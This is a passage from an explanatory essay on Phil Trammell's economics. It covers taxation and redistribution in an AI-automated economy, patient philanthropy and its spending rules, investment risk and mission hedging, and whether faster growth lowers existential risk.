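Kulveit also doubts that governments would go on serving people they no longer needed as workers, soldiers or officials. Trammell and Patel had anticipated this worry, arguing that people can get power from their ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that new technology may spread the ability to destroy widely. Kulveit answers that a biological weapon threatens people much more than a state run on machines, and that the state would have a reason to confine a population able to make such weapons. Kulveit's argument is stronger. In June 2026 Trammell himself said that AI-run political systems would probably outcompete others once they were much more efficient, which makes the essay's hope for democracy harder to defend.

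### Which taxes would work

If democratic governments survive, Trammell and Patel recommend Piketty's proposal of a worldwide tax on capital at rates that rise with wealth. They think one obstacle to redistribution would disappear, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work.

Taxing capital would slow growth more than it does today, however, because when machines build machines, lower saving slows growth permanently. For example, a 20% tax on capital income would cut capital's growth from 20% a year to 16% if recipients spent all the money. After 50 years, the economy would have less than a fifth of the capital it would have had without the tax. Trammell and Patel accept this kind of slowdown because they see almost no other way to limit inequality.

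Owners could also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she will need most of a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, she will need less than a year. Robot factories would not need a trained workforce nearby, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into space.

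Today large countries can pressure tax havens, as the United States did in 2010 when it made Swiss banks report American account holders. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might grow too powerful to pressure. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

They also favor taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones. About half of what people leave at death is unplanned, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. Mowshowitz objects that the tax may not reach the very rich, because they may stop dying.

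Taxes on land avoid both problems, because nobody can move land abroad or make less of it. But a government cannot collect more than the land earns, and only about 5% of income comes from natural resources. Urban land would add something, though much of its value comes from being near other people and their businesses. The revenue might pay for basic public services, but the tax would not contain inequality when nearly all other income goes to capital.

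Trammell and Patel suggest further measures, such as helping small savers pool their money, making it easier for companies to go public, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could define spending well enough for the spending requirement, and expects enormous waste if they tried.

A note added to the essay on January 3, 2026 discusses a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally. In an economy where capital alone drives growth, this tax causes no inefficiency, because it takes the same fraction of spending every year and so nobody gains by spending sooner. It still redistributes, because a constant consumption tax at rate *t* has the same effect as a one-time tax of *t*/(1 + *t*) on existing wealth, plus a tax at the same rate on any wages, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. For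 example, a 100% consumption tax halves what any fortune can buy, whenever its owner spends it.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore make consumption taxes the main source of revenue once machines have replaced most labor. They recommend direct taxes on capital mainly for a later stage, in which AI systems use most resources for their own purposes and little reaches human consumers.

| Stage | Main tax | Taxes on AI |
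|---|---|---|
| Today | Wages, with consumption taxes in support | None required |
| Machines do the work and people do the consuming | Consumption, with capital income as a backup | On AI services sold to households |
| AI systems also absorb most resources | Capital held by AI systems | On computing power and robots |

Taxes on wages could not pay for the second stage. In their model, if a 1% rise in take-home pay leads people to work 0.5% more, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, but under 5% when labor's share is 5%. In the third stage, the best annual tax on AI systems' capital equals the human discount rate, which they put at about 4%, so a more patient society would tax less. A higher tax would let people consume more now but leave less capital to grow for later.

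Trammell and Patel want to tax capital sooner than Korinek and Lockwood do, partly because they assume that larger fortunes can earn higher returns. Korinek and Lockwood mostly assume that everyone earns the same return. If large fortunes do earn more, a flat consumption tax slows the concentration of wealth but does not stop it, as the January note acknowledges. To stop it, the tax would have to take a larger fraction of larger fortunes. Trammell and Patel also want ownership to be widespread because they expect the owners of capital to hold power. Since the case for the capital tax rests partly on unequal returns, Trammell's softer view of access to investments weakens it too, although unequal saving and the concern about power still support it.

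### Cash, funds or shares

In June 2026 Trammell and Ho compared ways for governments to distribute the money, setting aside how they would raise it. They ranked the proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

These policies can be ranked by how much influence they give citizens over companies. Private philanthropy ranks last because it gives them none. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, ranks next, since citizens who receive it can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares for its citizens, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital ranks first because it gives every citizen income-earning assets and not only cash, so citizens can vote and collect dividends directly. The ranking is not exact, since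 one large fund might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders could.

The most extreme idea Trammell and Ho describe is giving each citizen a piece of valuable equipment with a switch that can shut it down. Workers can strike today, and the switch would preserve some of that power after machines had replaced them. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be very dangerous if badly done. It answers Kulveit better than the essay's appeal to destructive weapons, because citizens could use the switches to shut down machines that such a state would depend on. They would have to get the switches installed while they still had enough influence to insist.

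People worry about relying on cash because a government might stop paying citizens it no longer needs. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since every rich country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people who do not work. Citizens who wanted more security could also use their cash to buy shares. Trammell and Ho do not choose between providing cash and providing capital. The state might still have reason to provide capital directly if people would save too little, if widespread ownership protected everyone from domination by a few, or if a large fund could invest more cheaply than individuals.

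In the interview with Patel, Imas preferred shares to a cash payment that depended on whoever was in power, but pointed out that a government might buy shares in the wrong companies. Trammell suggested that governments raise money through a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, and use it to buy shares for everyone. He hoped they would not seize a company that happened to be famous.

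## When philanthropists should spend, and whether faster growth is dangerous

Years before he wrote about who would own an automated economy, Trammell argued that donors who care about the distant future should usually invest their money now and give it away much later, perhaps after centuries. He developed the theory in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) and defended it in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (2020).

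### Why waiting might pay

The argument for giving later relies on investors' impatience. Suppose an investment returns 6% a year, while making someone better off gets 4% more expensive each year because people are getting richer. If investors are content with that return, they must value their wellbeing next year about 2% less than their wellbeing now. A donor who doesn't discount in this way can do about 2% more good with the same money for each year they wait, which compounds to nearly seven times as much after a century. This works even if growth stops, as long as investors stay impatient.

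Land prices show the same gap. Trammell estimates that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells such a lease therefore pays only about 10% of the price to have the land from year 100 onward.

Trammell used an extreme example to show how few assumptions the argument requires. At 4.4% a year, a fund grows 165,000-fold in 279 years. If investors in rich countries get 2% richer each year, they will be 250 times richer by then. He calculated that giving them the fund would still create more welfare than giving the original money to the world's poorest people today. He doesn't recommend doing this. The example assumes that more money always adds to wellbeing, however rich people become, and that a benefit to a poor person counts no more than an equal benefit to a rich one.

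In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) objects that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gave them $10 billion and they earned 7% a year, they or their heirs would have about $8.7 trillion after a century. If they would rather spend it now, it is not obvious why a donor should decide otherwise. One reason, in Trammell's theory, is that people give little weight to descendants who will live long after them. But a donor who acts on this reason overrules poor people alive today for the sake of people not yet born. Trammell accepts that patient philanthropy is a mistake if later benefits really matter less.

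Patience does not mean never spending. For a donor who is a cause's only funder and earns a steady return, the standard rule is to spend this fraction of the fund each year:

*r* − (*r* − *d*)/*n*,

where *r* is the return, *d* is the discount rate and *n* measures how fast extra spending loses its value (the η of the saving model described earlier). With a return of 5% and *n* equal to 1.5, a donor with a discount rate of 0.1% spends about 1.7% a year, and one with a rate of 2% spends 3%. The rest of the return stays invested. From equal starts, the patient donor's fund is about 3.5 times the size of the other after a century, and pays out more each year from about year 43.

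The best plan changes when patient and impatient donors support the same cause. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that in the simplest settings impatient donors fund the early years and patient donors fund the later ones.

Suppose the two donors above start with $100 million each and commit to their plans in advance. The impatient donor spends $4.7 million in the first year, instead of the $3 million the rule gives for a lone funder, and runs out of money after about 33 years. The patient donor spends nothing until then, while the patient fund grows to about $530 million, and then takes over at the level the impatient donor had reached, about $9 million a year. If the patient donor started earlier, the money would go to years that already had more funding than that donor thought they needed.

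If the donors can't commit, the impatient one can gain a further advantage by spending even faster, knowing that the patient donor will step in when the money is gone.

Trammell has guessed that a perfectly patient donor who shares a narrow cause with one ordinary donor of equal wealth should wait about 50 years before spending. If the goal is to raise human consumption in general, which nearly everyone's spending already does, his guess is around a thousand years. He admits that a fund would probably not survive that long, but he thinks waiting would still do the most good on average.

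### Whether now is an unusually good time to spend

All this could be wrong if the present is a rare chance to affect the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live at the hinge of history, because the next few centuries will determine whether humanity survives its own technology. William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, argued in 2019 that the present is probably not the most influential time.

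MacAskill's case depends heavily on the prior probability that ours is the most influential century. If humanity will last a thousand centuries and each is equally likely to be the most influential, that probability is 0.1%. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't raises it only to about 9%. An obvious reply is that early centuries should have a higher prior, because early generations can make choices that all later ones have to live with.

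Trammell thinks influence rises and falls over time, and is greatest when people make decisions that are hard to reverse, such as writing a constitution. The early Christian councils that decided whether converts had to be circumcised, for example, affected billions of people. Even if we live in a period of high influence that will last for centuries, a donor could invest for decades and spend when influence is at one of its highest points within that period.

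He also expects later donors to know more. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have funded mosquito nets to prevent malaria, because nobody knew how the disease spread. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, answered that donors in the 1950s and 1960s could have worked against nuclear war or smallpox, and these still look like good choices. Trammell agreed that there were arguments on both sides. He was more confident that COVID-19 did not justify spending a patient fund, because most of the harm would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay.

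The plateau reply fails if the plateau is short. Money that earns 7% a year doubles in about a decade, so waiting ten years is better only if a dollar then does more than half as much good as a dollar now. A donor who expects AI to determine humanity's future within that decade has little reason to use a fund designed to last for centuries.

MacAskill has argued for saving much of the money available now for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, while still spending perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year on good opportunities today. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that charities can't expand suddenly and that projects take years to produce results. Other critics add that the money may arrive after a catastrophe, or when everyone else is rich enough to pay. The point that projects take years seems the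 strongest. It resembles Trammell's argument that some steps in research have to wait for others, however much money or labor is available.

### Whether a fund can last

A government might seize a long-lived fund, or its trustees might start to serve themselves. The donor can account for this by adding the yearly chance of losing the fund to the discount rate in the spending rule. The patient donor in the earlier example should then spend 2.1% a year if that chance is 0.5%, and 3.1% if it is 2%. A fund with a 2% yearly risk has about a 13% chance of lasting a century, and 3.1% is slightly more than the impatient donor spends when there is no such risk. Extreme patience therefore makes sense only if the risk stays well below 2% a year.

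Few past attempts to invest money for the distant future are encouraging. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to be invested for generations. According to Trammell, Philadelphia spent its share early and Boston put its share into low-yielding bonds. Another American set up a trust to pay his descendants after a thousand years, but his children sued and won the money, partly by arguing that the trust would take over the world. Another obstacle is that American foundations have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, though a trust can avoid this rule.

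Critics also point to the many failed waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments). In *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, an online exchange on the subject, Trammell answers that a new fund could still have a real chance of lasting a thousand years, even if a vast number of others had failed. He is right about the logic, but applying the rule requires an estimate of the yearly risk, which his answer doesn't provide.

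Value drift is harder to plan for than theft because some drift is good. The Rhodes scholarships originally excluded women, and trustees bound forever by the founder's wishes would have kept excluding them. A donor wants trustees who will correct mistakes without abandoning the purpose, but it is hard to write legal terms that allow one and forbid the other.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, set up the fund to try the idea on a small scale. Trammell helped develop it and joined its four-person management committee, as Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported. The fund started with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and aimed to raise $100 million. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it began as a special trust inside Founders Pledge's British charity, which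 planned to make it independent after about ten years.

In 2025 the fund was still part of Founders Pledge, which listed Trammell among its people and produced a *PPF impact report 2025*. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge: Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes it as an emergency fund for humanity's long-term future that will invest until exceptional opportunities appear. Four years is too short to test this plan, because it might take centuries.

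### How much risk donors should take

A donor who waits has to choose investments. Several writers in effective altruism recommended unusually risky ones, sometimes bought with borrowed money, and Trammell once agreed with them. He changed his mind in *Against much financial risk tolerance*, an essay he wrote after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, ending a large source of donations.

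Some of those writers relied on the Kelly rule, under which an investor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose you can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. If you bet everything each time, your average wealth after ten rounds is 6.2 times what you started with, but you have a 0.6% chance of having anything left. Under the Kelly rule, you bet 20% of your wealth each time. Over enough rounds, this almost certainly leaves you richer than betting any other fixed fraction.

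Trammell calls this argument a red herring. A donor should maximize the expected good done, and the Kelly rule, the strategy that probably ends with the most money, can do badly in rare cases where money matters most. The rule is right only if the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount, which means *n* equals 1. Most estimates of *n* for individuals are well above 1.

The difference matters a great deal in a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, in which the best share of wealth to hold in stocks is their extra return over safe bonds, divided by *n* times the variance of stock returns. The table assumes an extra return of 5% and a standard deviation of 14%, as Trammell does.

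| *n* | Share of wealth in stocks |
|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly rule) | 255% |
| 2 | 128% |
| 4.25 | 60% |

In the first row, the investor borrows $1.55 for every dollar of their own. Ordinary investors hold about 60% in stocks, although the way they save suggests that *n* is much lower than 4.25. Trammell thinks they have good reasons for caution that the model leaves out. Stock prices crash more often than they do in the model, and sudden cuts in spending are disruptive. A charity that loses its funding, for example, may have to move to a smaller office and lay off staff.

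Trammell argues that even small donors to a large cause should be cautious about investment risk. When one donor's stocks go up, other donors' stocks usually do too, so the cause already has more money when the small donor has more to give. Small donors often overlook this because their own gift is too small to change the value of the next dollar, and twice as much money buys twice as many mosquito nets. Risk that other donors don't share, such as the risk of founding a startup, is more acceptable. He concludes that donors should take only slightly more risk than people take with their own savings, which leaves little room for borrowing to invest. He makes an exception for donors with good reason to think that markets underestimate AI.

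In the comments, one reader concluded that his arguments favored taking more risk. A donor can use extra money to help more people who need it as much as the first ones did, so the value of each additional dollar falls slowly. Trammell accepts a version of this point. It is strongest for global poverty, where many people still need help, and weaker for small fields with few good projects. The same reader noted that US government bonds lost about 13% in 2022, so they were less safe that year than the essay implies.

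Donors can also choose investments that pay off when their cause needs money most. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this mission hedging. Someone worried about AI might buy shares in AI companies so they have more money to spend on safety if AI advances quickly.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar does three times as much good if progress is fast. A diversified fund turns $100 into $110 either way. AI shares turn it into $130 if progress is fast and $80 if it is slow. The shares earn less on average but do about 7% more good. If they track progress poorly, ending at $110 when it is fast and $100 when it is slow, the diversified fund does more good.

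For AI, the available hedges have tracked progress poorly. From 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between an American industry's revenue and its stock returns was only about 0.2. Up to 2021, a semiconductor index tracked AI performance hardly better than the S&P 500 did. With correlations this low, a diversified portfolio usually does more good than a hedge, especially if the donor can borrow cheaply. Fast progress also leaves less time for investments to grow before the money is needed, which further weakens the case for hedging. These figures predate the AI chip boom, and the correlation may well be higher now. But Trammell cautions that even then, AI shares might do best in a world where AI is under control, which is where money for safety matters least. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* also warns that a donor who hedges for one cause gives up some freedom to switch to another.

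### Why faster growth might make humanity safer

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down to reduce such risks can instead increase them, because stagnation is safe only if no dangerous technology exists already. A world that stopped developing after it had built nuclear weapons would face a risk every year that they would be used. If that yearly risk never fell, catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

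Faster growth shortens the time society spends at each stage of technology. If a dangerous stage carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts a century, the total risk is about 18%. If growth doubles and the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk falls to about 10%.

Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety, because richer people miss lost consumption less and have more to lose by dying. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, measured so that life is barely worth living at 1. Someone with a consumption of 10 would then give up nine times as large a share of it as someone with a consumption of 2 for the same small cut in the risk of death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this logic to a planner who chooses how much of society's consumption to sacrifice for safety. Under broad conditions, risk first rises with technology and then falls as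 safety becomes affordable. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. Faster growth may raise the risk at first, but it makes the risk start falling sooner.

Faster growth may still be dangerous if it leaves people less time to test each technology. The example below is much cruder than the model in the paper. Existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year, new technology adds a risk that quadruples whenever the growth rate doubles, and the danger ends once technology has improved by a factor of about 2.7.

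| Yearly growth of technology | Years in danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 19% |
| 1% | 100 | 12% |
| 2% | 50 | 10% |
| 4% | 25 | 12% |
| 8% | 12.5 | 19% |

The safest growth rate in this example is 2%. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk. Above it, faster growth still raises consumption but also raises total risk, so society has to trade one against the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest rate is typically positive and may easily be high, but they don't establish whether the growth that full automation might bring would exceed it. If the added risk only doubled whenever growth doubled, faster growth would always be safer in this example.

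The order of inventions also matters, because an acceleration that brings forward dangerous technologies but not safeguards could raise the total risk. Trammell has since worked on this question at Stanford, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper alone while at Columbia University, with Trammell as a mentor. It already included a pessimistic case, in which catastrophe may be unavoidable because risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research has steeply diminishing returns.

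Critics in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubted that wealth would make countries cautious, since governments may build dangerous weapons out of fear of their rivals, however rich they are. This objection is serious because a planner who acts for everyone has no rivals. In *High risk, low reward*, as summarized on the forum, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the early model links risk to consumption, while the worst risks probably come from technology. The later version with Trammell answers part of this criticism by making technology the source of danger, but it does not show that real governments will spend on safety as the planner does.

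### Which future a rescue would save

The growth model is about whether civilization survives. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) points out that the value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what kind of world would have suffered it. Some catastrophes are more likely in worlds with worse futures.

Suppose human nature is equally likely to be peaceful or violent, and that the future is worth 100 in a peaceful world and 20 in a violent one. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either world, so preventing the impact saves a future worth 60 on average. A war that ends civilization has a 1% chance of happening in the peaceful world and a 9% chance in the violent one. If we prevent such a war, there is a 90% chance that we live in the violent world, so the future we save is worth only 28 on average. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore does more than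 twice as much good if the risk comes from asteroids rather than war.

Suppose the violent future were worth −20 because it contained more suffering than happiness. Preventing the asteroid impact would still be worth 40, but preventing the war would be worth −8, so it would do harm on average.

These numbers depend on war being strong evidence of a bad future. Commenters on the essay objected that a nuclear war might start by accident or because of one leader in one crisis, and would then be weak evidence of how people will behave in a thousand years. Trammell conceded that groups working against nuclear war also prevent accidents, so their work might not differ much from deflecting asteroids. Another commenter suggested encouraging people to care about a wider range of beings. Trammell liked the idea because such work would reduce the risk of war only if it made people kinder, so the worlds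 it saved would tend to be good ones.
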